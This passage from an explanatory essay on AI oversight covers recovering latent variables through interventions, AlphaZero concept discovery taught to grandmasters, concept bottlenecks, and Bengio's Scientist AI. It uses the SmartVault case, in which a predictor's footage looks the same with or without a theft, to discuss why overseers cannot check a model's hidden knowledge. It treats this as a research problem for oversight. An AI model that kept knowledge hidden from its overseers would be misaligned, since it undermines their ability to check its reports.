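3. Every latent variable undergoes two different interventions of this kind.

Even if the sensors mix the variables non-linearly, and no labels show which two interventions acted on the same variable, the data determine the latent variables except for their order and scale. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that interventions can't determine the order and scale without more direct supervision.

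Other theorems replace one condition with another. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) shows that interventions covering every variable are enough if the sensors only add the variables together in fixed proportions. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang, 2022) proves that, with less precise interventions, each recovered variable still mixes the true one with only a few others.

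A perfect fake breaks the first condition because it produces the same readings as the real diamond. The theorem then gives no guarantee about which one is in the room, so engineers again need a better sensor. The second condition is hard to meet for concepts about people, such as consent. A doctor can change a patient's consent only indirectly, by changing what the patient knows, wants or fears. The third condition is demanding, since a system with 100 latent variables would need 200 interventions.

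Even when all the conditions hold, the recovered variables have no names, so somebody has to work out which one represents the diamond. They also might not be the variables people want. If the world's latent variables are the positions of a million objects, "the diamond is in the room" is a function of one of them rather than a variable itself. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) adds that a model can recover the right variables and still mispredict how real actions affect them, unless further assumptions hold.

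### Teaching people the model's concepts

If a predictor's concepts differ from ours, we could also learn its concepts instead of changing the predictor. Chess is a good place to try this because programs play far better than people. AlphaZero already shares many of our chess concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read them accurately from its network, although it had never seen a human game.

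Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its preferred continuation with worse ones, and searched for a direction *v* in activation space that consistently favours the preferred one:

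make |*v*|<sub>1</sub> as small as possible, such that *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*

Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> are the network's activations in the preferred and worse continuations. Keeping |*v*|<sub>1</sub> small favours directions that use few neurons, where |*v*|<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries.

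The researchers tested each direction found this way by trying to teach its concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know it. This eliminated 97.6% of the directions as no use for teaching. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Each improved by 6 to 42 percentage points.

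In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left the opposing king weaker, which later justified giving up the queen for two less valuable pieces. The researchers struggled to say exactly what this puzzle had in common with the concept's other puzzles.

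The study is a proof of concept. It had no control group, the second set of puzzles might have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves in general. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

Chess players can also check a new idea by playing it out and seeing who wins. An owner learning a predictor's concepts from footage of the vault can't check them this way when the footage looks the same with or without a theft. The selection process is also a problem for oversight because it keeps concepts that a weaker program can learn quickly from examples, so it may discard the ones that are hardest for people to understand.

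### The cost in accuracy, and concepts nobody named

Teaching people doesn't reduce predictive accuracy, because it doesn't change the model, but a strict concept bottleneck can reduce it a great deal. A hundred yes-or-no concepts carry at most 100 bits, while even heavily compressed video uses many thousands of bits per second, so a SmartVault predictor restricted to 100 concepts could forecast only the outline of a scene. Engineers could add a second channel for the remaining detail, but the predictor might then send everything through that channel and leave the concepts unused.

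By contrast, training on human similarity judgments improved performance. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave models a single labelled example of each category, this training raised accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs chosen because they mislead vision models, it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* says the method needs very little computing. In these tests, models sort images into categories that people invented, which is where human structure should help most. The tests don't measure how well a model forecasts the next frame of video.

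Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI need not predict worse than a language model. It can judge statements about how a text continues, so an ideal Predictor could recover the probability of every next word. They haven't tested this, and averaging over latent statements adds computation to each answer. LawZero also intends to train the Predictor from scratch rather than build on an existing language model.

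Labels and concept bottlenecks preserve only the concepts that someone has listed. Similarity judgments can affect much more than the items people judged, since judgments about 1,854 objects reorganised how the models represented more than a million photographs. However, they include only distinctions that people notice in pictures. Interventions and the AlphaZero method can find variables that have no name, but people then have to work out what those variables mean.

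Latent statements cover anything that a sentence can express, including questions that nobody asked during training. An overseer could ask whether a surgical plan would turn a dog's molecules into their mirror images, even if no document had mentioned such an operation. Someone would still have to think of the question, unless the Explainer proposed it. The Explainer searches for statements that help answer the question it receives. Mentioning the molecules would help if the overseer asked whether the dog would be alive in a month, but not if she asked whether its heart would be beating when the operation ended.
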